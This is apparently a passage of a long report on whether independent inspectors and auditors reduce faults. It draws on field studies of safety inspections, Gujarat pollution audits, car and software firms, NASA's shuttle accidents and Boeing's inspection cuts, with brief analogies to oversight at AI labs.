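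The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of from the logs employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and demand better ones, so recorded injuries can go up after a visit while real injuries go down. In the late 1980s the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. An AI lab that starts looking harder for incidents may also report more of them while becoming safer.

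Levine suggested that injuries may have fallen because employers fixed the violations that inspectors found, learned something from the inspector, or became more alert to danger in general. Only the last is greater care in the ordinary sense, and the study could not separate these explanations. The comparison firms also knew that an inspector might come, so the study measured the effect of a visit but left out whatever employers in both groups were already doing because a visit was possible.

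A larger federal programme gave less impressive results at first. It also chose workplaces by lottery, from those with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises a study of 13,251 of these workplaces by the same three researchers. Workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years. The programme inspected only 80 percent of those chosen, and for them the reduction was 4 percent. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this large about 7 percent of the time.

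That figure probably understates the effect, because the regulator inspected 24 percent of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. A later paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. It also estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most.

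Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below a past injury rate at which the regulator became much more likely to inspect. An inspection led to about 1.6 fewer cases per 100 full-time workers in which someone lost days, changed jobs or had their duties restricted. Several older studies, which lacked random selection, had found no effect. The newer evidence makes a modest reduction likely, and an inspection cost the federal regulator only about $3,400.

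### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Employers don't choose or pay government safety inspectors, but companies choose and pay many of the private auditors who inspect them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, this arrangement had made audit reports almost worthless. The state requires heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year, and each plant hires its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

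*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

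The other plants kept the old system, and late in the second year the colleges checked a sample of them too. Auditors had reported that 93 percent met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. Nearly three-quarters of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

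The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding auditors who were more honest. Some false reporting continued. For particles, 39 percent of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

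Plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audit. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is because the regulator mostly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the excess was less than 50 percent. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly at plants that expected somebody to act on them.

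Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they could not say how much each part contributed. They argued that the parts depend on each other. Auditors whom nobody checks could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, one known for leniency would still find customers, even with occasional checks. There is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, since reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude.

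The repeated readings are also the best available reply to Deming's objection that two inspectors can relax because neither would have to answer alone for a fault. In Gujarat, the second reading showed whether the first was honest, and auditors could not know in advance which readings the colleges would repeat. Even at plants under the old system, where auditors had not expected any checks, they also reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked their work, though Duflo and colleagues treated this finding as tentative. Checking one reading in five was enough, and it costs much less than doing every audit twice.

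### Auditors in supply chains

In 2012 auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some trapped behind locked exits, which the standard forbade. Clothing and electronics brands rely heavily on such audits to find out how their suppliers treat workers.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid.

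Audit teams also reported 4 percent fewer violations when they included someone who had audited that factory before. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may look again in the places where the last visit found problems and so tend to miss the same things both times. Short and colleagues recommended rotating auditors for both reasons. Few of the audit-firm managers they interviewed worried about sending the same people back, and several said it could make an audit quicker and cheaper because the auditors already knew the factory.

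Training also made a difference. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Having a team member with a graduate degree had no detectable effect. Mixed teams of men and women reported 7 percent more violations than all-male teams. Auditors said in interviews that female workers, who are the majority in many of these factories, spoke more openly to female auditors, while some male managers found it hard to open up to them. If so, a mixed team hears things that an all-male team would miss however carefully it worked. All-female teams reported almost as many violations as mixed teams, and the difference could easily be chance.

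These results are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Nobody randomly assigned who would pay, and nobody repeated the audits to find the true number of violations, so a team that reported more may sometimes have been too strict. The effect of payment is also much smaller than the change in Gujarat. One possible reason is that buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so suppliers were less free than the Gujarat plants to shop for a lenient auditor. If so, letting a company choose its auditor biases audits more than having it pay for them, but the settings differ in too many other ways to be confident.

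### Checkers on the maker's own staff

All the auditors and safety inspectors in these field studies came from outside the firm they checked. Those in Gujarat were also outsiders under the old rules, yet they falsely reported 29 percent of readings as clean. Working for a different organisation therefore does not by itself make a checker independent. The same concern applies to outside assessors whom an AI lab selects and pays.

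None of the studies compared a reviewer who reports to the head of production with one in a separate department, so they don't show how many more faults, if any, will escape at OpenAI now that its reviewers report through an executive who also runs research. Staff reviewers may face less pressure than Gujarat auditors did, because developers can't hire a new reviewer for each model and a reviewer's monthly salary doesn't depend on the latest report. But they may also face more, because they have only one employer, who also decides on promotions, while a Gujarat audit team could have up to 15 plants as clients in a year and could withstand losing one.

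The closest evidence on internal staff comes from finance, in a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang that Duflo and colleagues cite. At one credit rating agency, an internal surveillance team and a more business-oriented ratings team both assessed securities built from bundles of debt. The surveillance team was more accurate, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that checkers can keep some useful independence inside a firm if they have a different job from the people who need the sale. However, the study covers one agency and one type of product, and the surveillance team's better judgement did not prevent the agency from issuing ratings that it later had to lower.

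## What happened to defects when factories and software firms cut inspectors

The quality movement promised that a factory could improve its process, employ fewer inspectors and still ship fewer faulty products. Most of the firms that tried this made products such as cars, air conditioners and software, whose faults are common and soon cause someone trouble. In those industries, defects often fell when the people doing the work took over inspection. But before crediting the drop to the removal of inspectors, we need to know what replaced them and whether it was working before they left. We also need to know who counted the defects, because a factory that stops looking for faults will find fewer, and whether someone separate was still checking.

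### Room air conditioners in America and Japan

In 1981 and 1982 David Garvin of Harvard Business School visited almost every American plant that made room air conditioners, and went to Japan to study plants there. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market* reported his results in August 1983. The median American plant had 63.5 defects per 100 units on the assembly line, while the median Japanese plant had less than one.

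American manufacturers disputed the comparison. An executive at Emerson Quiet Kool said that companies defined defects very differently, and that Emerson counted paint dots and crooked labels. The objection was reasonable, since a strict inspector can make a good factory look bad. But Garvin also measured escaped defects by counting service calls during the first year of warranty. This measure didn't depend on the factories' definitions, and few people call for service about a crooked label. American air conditioners needed service calls almost 17 times as often as Japanese ones.

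The Japanese plants made better use of the faults they found. They reviewed defect data daily, while the best American company did so ten times a month. Japanese repair staff sent detailed reports that reached the factory within a month, but American reports were vague and could take a year. Line supervisors at most Japanese plants put quality first, while most of their American counterparts put the production schedule first. More testing did not explain the difference in quality. Flower (1990), introducing an interview with Garvin, listed exhaustive testing among the things that everyone wrongly thought guaranteed quality.

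These factories were still inspecting, since someone had to collect the defect data they reviewed every day. They used inspection as Shingo recommended, feeding the results back into the process that caused the defects.

Some American companies responded by giving their quality staff more standing. Belding Products, which made air conditioners for brands including Frigidaire, did this while also asking more of its workers. It created several new posts. Ben Covey, the manager in one of them, had direct access to the company's president and ran quality circles, in which small groups of workers meet to solve production problems. Belding had previously filed away its figures on rejected units, but under Covey it reviewed them daily.

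Garvin compared different factories, so his figures don't show what happens when one factory dismisses its inspectors. Flower noted that how long production runs lasted and how plants handled layoffs also made a big difference. A plant that builds the same model for months with the same experienced people will probably make fewer mistakes, regardless of who inspects the result.

### The General Motors plant that Toyota took over

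A car plant in Fremont, California, offers a comparison over time. General Motors closed it in 1982, when its quality was among the worst in the company. It reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota, which ran daily operations. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992), a long study based on interviews at the plant, reports that about 85 percent of the hourly workers and the whole union leadership had come from the old Fremont plant.

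NUMMI's cars were much more reliable than the old plant's. On an index based on consumer surveys, they scored between 3.6 and 3.8, compared with 2.6 to 3.0 for the old plant's cars. That was just below the score for cars from Takaoka, the Toyota plant in Japan on which NUMMI was modelled. In 1989 the research firm J.D. Power surveyed new owners and found 117 problems per 100 NUMMI cars in the first 90 days, against an industry average of 151. NUMMI also used about 21 hours of labour per car, compared with 43 at the old plant, so the improvement did not come from extra hours of checking.

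The manager of NUMMI's stamping department, which pressed the body panels, told Adler that he wanted inspection to be everybody's job. His workers repaired faulty parts as they came off the line, while a typical American plant left this to a special group. Toyota gave NUMMI's workers a lot of help. They could pull a cord to stop the line, and on final assembly they pulled it about 100 times a day, which lost about 30 minutes of production per shift. Teams timed and wrote down the best method for each job, and mistake-proofing devices prevented many common errors. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that production workers received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months. A typical American car worker rarely got even 40 hours in the first year.

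Toyota put most of this in place before it required full output from the plant. It sent the first 450 team and group leaders to Takaoka for three weeks, then had them train the others. After the first car came off the line in December 1984, the plant took ten months to reach full production on a single shift.

NUMMI also kept more separate checking than its reputation suggests. The stamping department had no inspectors on its production line, but nine people made periodic inspections. The body shop checked every body for faulty metal or welds, and assembly ended with an inspection. General Motors, which had to sell most of the cars under its own name, audited the plant's quality every quarter. Its auditors had a different boss from the plant manager and a good reason to find faults.

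Other changes could explain some of the improvement. Many of the workers had been unemployed and were afraid of losing their jobs again. George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, answered that many other plants had closed and laid people off without improving like this, because their managers had gone on as before. The car was also new to Fremont. Toyota was already building it in Japan and had probably removed many of the features that made it hard to assemble. Adler thought the design could not be the whole explanation, since NUMMI performed almost as well as Takaoka. But the two plants shared a Toyota design, which could explain why they performed alike.

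The improvement was also less steady than the 1989 figure suggests. In 1990 owners reported 145 problems per 100 cars, slightly more than the industry average of 142. NUMMI had just introduced a new model and taken on several American suppliers, some of whose parts needed more work. A year later the count was back to 117. Workers who check their own assembly can do little about hidden faults in the parts they receive, and they have to learn again when the model changes.

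Production pressure sometimes weakened the workers' own checks too. Bob Silva, a team leader and union critic, complained that group leaders rushed to pull the cord again and restart the line, sometimes without finding out what was wrong. He thought managers were tracking who caused the stoppages. Adler's later interviews suggested that this had been a temporary problem, but *Teams at NUMMI* (Adler, 1996) reports that group leaders still sometimes rushed to restart the line when production fell behind. If this could happen at a plant that Toyota ran itself, it can presumably happen at a company less committed to letting workers stop the line.

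### Sixty-two car plants

One plant's results may reflect luck in its managers, so a comparison of many plants is more informative. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, reported on 62 plants from a worldwide study organised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They scored each plant on how closely it followed "lean production", a system based on Japanese practice that keeps few spare parts and little repair space, and so depends on workers to find and solve problems quickly. Among the 45 plants with data on both measures, leaner plants tended to have fewer defects, with a correlation of −0.63 (−1 would mean that one measure predicted the other perfectly).

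Technology did not explain the whole difference. Highly automated plants that scored as lean averaged 49 defects per 100 cars, while equally modern plants managed in the traditional way averaged 79.

*The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1995) measured escaped defects using J.D. Power's survey of a random sample of new owners, three months after purchase. It counted only the problems that an assembly plant controls, such as bad paint, rattles and water leaks. Owners have no reason to flatter the factory, so their reports are better evidence than a plant's own records. For plants that didn't sell cars in the United States, however, the researchers had to estimate a comparable figure from company data and surveys in other markets.

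The same choices make the count a poor guide to dangerous faults. It leaves out problems with the engine, transmission and steering, because these usually begin with the designer or supplier, and it cannot include a fault that first appears in the car's fourth year. A plant could rank first and still build a few cars with a deadly defect.

The study also doesn't show what happens when managers remove inspectors and change nothing else, because MacDuffie and Krafcik did not report the effect of the inspection item separately. They asked how far each plant had given quality inspection to production workers, but this was one of ten items in an index of personnel policies that also covered teamwork, pay, hiring and training. That index made up half of the lean score, and an index of spare stock and repair space made up the other half.

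MacDuffie (1995), in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance*, argued that such practices affect performance as a bundle, not individually. A worker responsible for spotting faults also needs training to recognise them and some confidence that reporting them is safe. If MacDuffie is right, a company that removes its inspectors without adopting the rest of the bundle has no reason to expect the results of the lean plants.

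Low defect rates could also have led plants to cut inspectors. Under Deming's rule for deciding when to inspect, a plant whose defect rate has fallen far enough should stop inspecting every item. The correlation between fewer inspectors and fewer defects would then appear even if the handover had not improved quality.

American manufacturers later narrowed the gap in defects with Japanese-run plants in a different way, mainly by changing technical parts of their production systems, with little change to how they organised work. According to figures Adler took from the study's second round, by 1993 Japanese-run plants in North America had 56 defects per 100 vehicles and the big three American companies' plants had 61. Teams included 76 percent of workers at the Japanese-run plants but only 6 percent at the American ones.

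Companies that did reorganise went through a risky period partway through. MacDuffie and Krafcik observed that when a crisis hits a plant during the change, its managers are strongly tempted to return to familiar methods, including separate quality inspection. MacDuffie and Krafcik saw this as a relapse, but it may also be sensible for a manager who doesn't yet trust the new process, since the faults are still there and someone has to catch them.

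Nobody appears to have run the decisive experiment, removing inspectors from half of a group of similar plants and changing nothing else. The factory evidence supports removing some inspectors after a broad programme has reduced defects, but gives much less support to removing them as a way to reduce defects.

### Microsoft and Yahoo

Software companies have a stronger case for cutting inspectors than car makers do. They can often repair a fault within hours by sending every user an update, which keeps many defects from doing much harm. They can also rerun thousands of tests automatically each time a programmer changes the code, which no factory inspector could do.

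Microsoft used to employ large numbers of test engineers alongside its developers. In July 2014, as the company prepared to announce layoffs, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Bloomberg that it often made sense for developers to test and fix their own work instead of leaving this to a separate team. The group that makes Azure DevOps, a set of tools for programmers, later described how it had combined the two jobs. Over about two and a half years, its engineers retired some 27,000 older tests, many of them slow and unreliable, gradually enough that they were never without tests. They also wrote smaller, faster tests that ran before they added new code to the product.

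Windows is harder to test because it has to run on a wide range of computers that Microsoft does not make. Michael Fortin, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote in November 2018 that development teams had taken over basic functional testing of Windows 10, while his own teams remained responsible for testing the system as a whole, so some separate checking had survived. Fortin reported that customers were contacting support less often than before. Support requests are a reasonable measure of the defects that reach customers, but Microsoft chose this measure and counted the requests itself.

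Fortin was writing a few weeks after the October 2018 Windows update deleted some users' files. Microsoft stopped distributing the update within days. It had received reports of lost files from about one in 10,000 installations. Volunteers who tried early versions had reported the same problem months before, but Microsoft had overlooked their reports among many others. A fault this rare hardly affects the average number of support requests, though it is serious for someone who loses years of photographs. The old test teams might have missed it as well, and Microsoft had released faulty updates before 2014.

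Yahoo went further and abolished its separate quality team, Tekla Perry reported in IEEE Spectrum in December 2015. Engineers then released code directly once it had passed automated checks. Two executives, Amotz Maimon and Jay Rossiter, told Perry that the change reduced errors and made releases much faster. They explained that without testers to catch their mistakes, engineers began to automate checks that people had done by hand. If so, Yahoo replaced some of the testers' work only after they had gone, the opposite order from NUMMI's.

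Yahoo's reported success is weak evidence because the executives who reported it had led the change, and companies rarely tell journalists about experiments that go badly. Yahoo's main products were also free websites that its engineers could correct quickly, so it could tolerate releasing some defects and learning from them.

### Outside approval of software changes

Many companies also require someone outside the development team to approve a change before it reaches users. The approver may be a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes. This approval is more like a lab's decision on whether to release a model than testing is, because the approver can block the change.

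DORA, a research group that Google bought in 2018, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. In its 2019 report, organisations that required formal outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA also looked for a link between more formal outside review and fewer failed changes, and found no evidence of one. It recommended that colleagues review each change during development, supported by automated tests.

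The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval committees than it looks, because one of DORA's four performance measures was how long a change takes to reach users. Waiting for a committee necessarily lengthens that time, so committees could lower a company's ranking without letting through any more faults.

The finding on failed changes is more relevant. DORA defined a failed change as one that degrades the service and needs a repair, such as an urgent fix or a return to the previous version. Respondents estimated what share of changes failed by picking a range. In 2019 the elite, high and medium performers all fell in the same range, from 0 to 15 percent, so if an approval board had cut failures from 10 percent to 5, the improvement would not have shown up in those groups. The measure also counts a page that loads slowly for an hour and a leak of medical records as one failure each.

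Companies may have set up approval boards because their systems were old and fragile, or because a bad failure had frightened them. The boards would then accompany poor performance without causing it. Still, the result fits a complaint many programmers make, that a committee which sees a change for five minutes is unlikely to find its faults and so doesn't know enough to judge which releases to stop.

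DORA's recommended alternative still has a second person review the change, usually a colleague on the same team. This is folded-in review, with its shared blind spots. The surveys give a company good reason to drop an approval board that adds little but delay, but they don't compare that board with a well-informed outside reviewer who has time to test the change.

Conditions have also changed since 2019, because AI now writes much of the code. DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people linked greater use of AI to faster but less stable delivery. Teams that produce changes faster also need to check them faster, whether developers or separate inspectors do the checking.

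### A trial of independent verification at NASA

The Software Engineering Laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had earlier tested the effect of adding separate checkers to two medium-sized software projects in flight dynamics, the work of calculating a spacecraft's orbit and orientation. It used independent verification and validation, in which a team with no part in writing a program examines its requirements, design and code, and tests the result. *A Practical Experience with Independent Verification and Validation* (Page, McGarry and Card, 1984) compared the two projects with two similar past ones on measures that included productivity and reliability. It concluded that the independent team had neither helped the development process nor improved the software.

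Goddard's result deserves more weight than Yahoo's because the researchers set out to measure the effect and published an unwelcome answer. It also shows that a checker can be organisationally separate and still add nothing users would notice.

But the comparison includes only four projects, and nobody assigned the independent teams at random. If the two newer projects were harder, or their developers less experienced, a second check could have helped without appearing to. The laboratory's developers had also built a series of similar programs and kept careful records of their errors. Deming would have expected further inspection to add least under these conditions, and a team writing an unfamiliar kind of program might have gained more from it.

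## What happened when high-hazard industries cut independent inspection

Managers elsewhere at NASA cut inspections of the space shuttle with far less experience to go on than Goddard's programmers had. The shuttle flew only a few times a year, and one leaking joint could kill its whole crew. Boeing later planned similar cuts in its aircraft factories, and the US Department of Agriculture let slaughterhouse staff take over some of federal meat inspectors' work. All three organizations argued that a well-controlled process needs fewer people checking its output. Deming's rule for deciding when to inspect is a reason for caution here, because an escaped defect can cost many thousands of times as much as an inspection.

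Investigators examined NASA and Boeing closely only after accidents, when they were looking for anything that had gone wrong. Some of the weaknesses they found were unrelated to the accidents.

### Challenger and the silent safety programme

The shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, was surprised that after many hours of testimony no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. In a teleconference the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against flying in cold weather. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call, and there was none on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

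The commission called this "the silent safety program". NASA had too few safety staff. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. NASA had also put safety staff under "the very organizations and activities whose efforts they are to check". At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety and quality offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. At Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware.

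The history of O-ring damage shows what these checkers could have contributed. Engineers found a problem with an O-ring in the type of joint that failed on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on at least eight of the next fifteen, which led up to Challenger's last launch. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 20. This doesn't prove that anything had changed, but Shewhart would have sent someone to look for a cause.

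Before damage to the space shuttle's O-rings increased, Kennedy Space Center had stopped inspecting the rings on site, and technicians had doubled the pressure of a leak test, which sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought that one or more of these changes had probably caused the extra damage. Nobody at NASA had analysed the trend, though the quality director at Marshall Space Flight Center said afterwards that "the data just jumps off the page" once somebody assembled the figures.

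The commission believed an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. That seems right, but having the safety offices report to a different boss might not have been enough. Marshall's quality staff had the O-ring data and failed to look at it properly, and five weeks after the accident they were still describing the joint in their reports as having a working backup. An independent office with too few people could have made the same mistakes.

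NASA had cut safety staff because it considered the shuttle "operational" after four test flights and expected routine flying to need less safety work. Marshall's safety staff shrank while the number of flights rose. The Rogers Commission called this reasoning faulty, since the shuttle was still a new system with little history.

### NASA's second round of cuts

Seven more astronauts died on 1 February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also examined how NASA had organised its safety work, and found many of the faults that the Rogers Commission had described 17 years earlier.

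After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters, but most safety staff at the space centres still depended on funding from the programmes they checked. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, admired Deming and tried to apply his management principles. As NASA understood them, these included the idea that checks and balances were unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive, and that the people doing the work should be mainly responsible for its quality. This interpretation leaves out Deming's exception for mistakes that are inevitable but intolerable. NASA also had a simpler reason to cut inspection, because the shuttle's inflation-adjusted budget fell by about 40 percent in a decade.

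In 1995 an outside committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and advised NASA to reduce its safety and quality staff "without reducing safety". José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, protested in a letter to President Clinton. He explained that a government team and a contractor's team had historically cross-checked each other's work on the shuttle, and that NASA now wanted to save money by ending the cross-checks.

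In 1996 NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor took over "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA kept what it called "insight", gained through reviews and performance figures. Government staff would look less at the shuttle and more at the contractor's data about it. John Logsdon, a member of the Columbia accident board, called the decision to hand over operations and back off from oversight "a mistake", Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

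NASA's Kennedy Space Center cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80 percent. Marshall Space Flight Center cut its government inspection points from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002, or 72 percent. Contractor inspections at Marshall also fell, from 821,000 to 461,000, so they did not make up for the lost government inspections.

These figures alone do not show that NASA cut too far. Kennedy still inspected nearly every task where a failure could destroy the shuttle or end its mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the list of required inspections included some redundant ones and left out many critical items. A sensible review could have cut some inspections and added others. But managers rarely changed the list except after an obvious problem, and nearly everyone the board interviewed at Kennedy thought the remaining inspections were inadequate.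 Inspectors had been asking since about 2001 for a final look at each main engine before it was installed. Kennedy refused for lack of staff, so they inspected the engines informally.

### Twenty rejections in 141,127 inspections

Inspectors at Kennedy could formally reject a contractor's work, which put the fault on record. Between October 2000 and March 2003 they made 141,127 inspections and recorded 20 rejections, or 0.014 percent. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that about one in 7,000 inspected jobs was faulty.

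Neither the Columbia Accident Investigation Board nor the technicians and inspectors it interviewed believed this. Quality managers at Kennedy had discouraged inspectors from rejecting work and told them to help the contractor fix problems on the spot, which nobody then recorded. Some witnesses said managers played inspectors off against one another until someone accepted work that had first been refused. Parts stamped "ground test only" had flown in space. After the accident, reviewers examined about 16,500 work documents and found 310 instances of steps left open, all of which earlier layers of checking had missed.

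Fixing a fault on the spot is quick and friendly, and it may produce a perfectly good shuttle, but process control loses the information it needs. A chart of Kennedy's rejections would have shown an almost flawless process with no causes to look for. Kennedy had also dropped the system that reported each remedy to the person who first noticed the problem, and replaced it with a database run by the contractor.

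By then, Kennedy's quality managers were concentrating on ISO 9001, the standard for quality management systems. The board thought the standard's principles were sound but better suited to manufacturing and other repetitive work, such as running an airline. An airline mechanic might perform a procedure dozens of times a week, while a shuttle technician might perform it three or four times a year. At that rate, a technician gets little practice, and collecting enough results for a useful control chart would take years.

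### What the Columbia board did and did not blame

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board discussed the inspection cuts at Kennedy and Marshall in a chapter on problems that had not directly caused the accident. It described the weaknesses in quality assurance as "unrelated to the Columbia accident", although they could contribute to a future one. NASA already knew from earlier flights that foam was falling off the tank, so it did not need an extra inspector to discover this.

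The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's culture and structure as much responsibility for the accident as the foam that struck the wing. It also faulted the safety organisation, whose staff sat on the teams that discussed the strike while Columbia was in orbit but were largely silent. Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing could not get managers to request them, so they had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. An effective safety office could have insisted that managers prove the wing was sound instead.

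The safety staff stayed silent partly because of money. Programmes bought safety services from the space centres, so the shuttle programme paid the people who were supposed to challenge it. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official advised the shuttle's managers on safety and also ran the review used to tell headquarters whether the shuttle was safe to launch, which meant he was reviewing his own work. The programme also had more information and more analysts than the safety staff, so they could either approve its engineering or try to win an argument in a meeting.

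The board included the inspection cuts in its history of how this safety system weakened, as one of several changes in the 1990s. The cuts are therefore part of the accident's background, but the board never claimed that restoring the inspections would have saved the crew.

The years without an accident are weak evidence that the cuts were safe. From the start of the contract to Columbia's last launch, 33 shuttle flights returned safely. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so these flights ruled out only a rate above about 9 percent. An expert panel reviewed the contract in November 1996 and found that it had created no unacceptable risks. By 1999, after several close calls, NASA had asked another team for a review, and that team reported that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

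The board pointed to two better models: the navy's submarine safety programme and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks whether the US Air Force's rockets are ready to launch. About 2.9 percent of the rockets Aerospace had checked failed, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The board credited Aerospace with reducing engineering errors, but the comparison doesn't show by how much, because the Air Force may also have bought better-proven rockets or spent more on each one.

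### Boeing's plan to remove second checks

In late 2018 Boeing told its machinists' union that it would eliminate thousands of quality checks it no longer thought necessary. Boeing had just over 3,000 quality inspectors in the Seattle area, who typically checked and signed off each job after a mechanic had finished it. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs*, the company planned to cut about 450 inspector posts in 2019 and perhaps as many in 2020.

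Boeing's argument for the plan resembled Shingo's. GeekWire reported that Boeing was introducing robotic riveting and precision machining, which the company said would make assembly more "mistake-proof". If a machine can't drill a hole in the wrong place, an inspector doesn't need to measure the hole. Boeing expected the changes to improve quality and reduce rework.

The union replied that Boeing was hiding defects to justify the cuts. The Herald's *Boeing revamps quality control* reported that the union's newspaper had accused managers of pressing inspectors to have faults fixed without recording them, and of then showing the fall in defects to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers. One inspector told The Herald that the figures improved "only because the defects aren't being identified". If this was true, Boeing had repeated the practice that made Kennedy's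 rejection rate meaningless. However, both the union and the inspector had an interest in protecting inspectors' jobs.

Boeing went ahead with its plan to replace inspectors even after crashes of its 737 Max in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators linked those crashes to the design of the plane's flight controls, which a second check of a mechanic's work would not have corrected. The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors* reported in May 2019 that Boeing would transfer the displaced inspectors to other jobs.

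Fortune (2024) reported that the machinists' union, IAM, fought the plan for years and eventually took its case to the FAA. The union won at least part of the argument. It announced that Boeing had reinstated critical inspections, and praised its local representatives for protecting both quality and jobs. By January 2024, Boeing said it had 20 percent more quality inspectors for its commercial planes than in 2019. So the company had already reversed its staffing policy before the accident that many people blame on that policy. But having more inspectors doesn't show that Boeing had restored every useful inspection.

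### How four bolts went missing

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 at about 14,800 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an exit that the airline did not need. Four bolts should have held the plug down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, concluded that they were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane. Its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), reconstructs how the plane came to be delivered without them.

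Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier, delivered the body of the plane to Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, at the end of August 2023 with the plug installed. On 1 September Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug and asked Spirit's workers at the factory to replace them. On 6 September a contract mechanic and a contract inspector working for Spirit both recorded that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's quality staff found that somebody had only painted over them. The mechanic had apparently confused this plane with another. Five days later Boeing's staff rejected the rivets again, after Spirit had declared them acceptable.

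Up to this point the second check had worked well, and the people who did it worked for a different company from those who had done the repair. But replacing the rivets required opening the plug, and someone opened it on 18 September. This job was rare, and the worker who usually did it was on leave. None of the door team members the NTSB interviewed knew who had opened the plug.

Boeing required a removal record whenever somebody disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. The record would have listed the steps for reinstalling the door plug and required an inspector to sign for the result, but nobody created one. On the evening of 19 September, when no door-team members were on duty, somebody closed the plug without its bolts. A photograph that workers exchanged that evening while discussing how to finish the cabin shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty.

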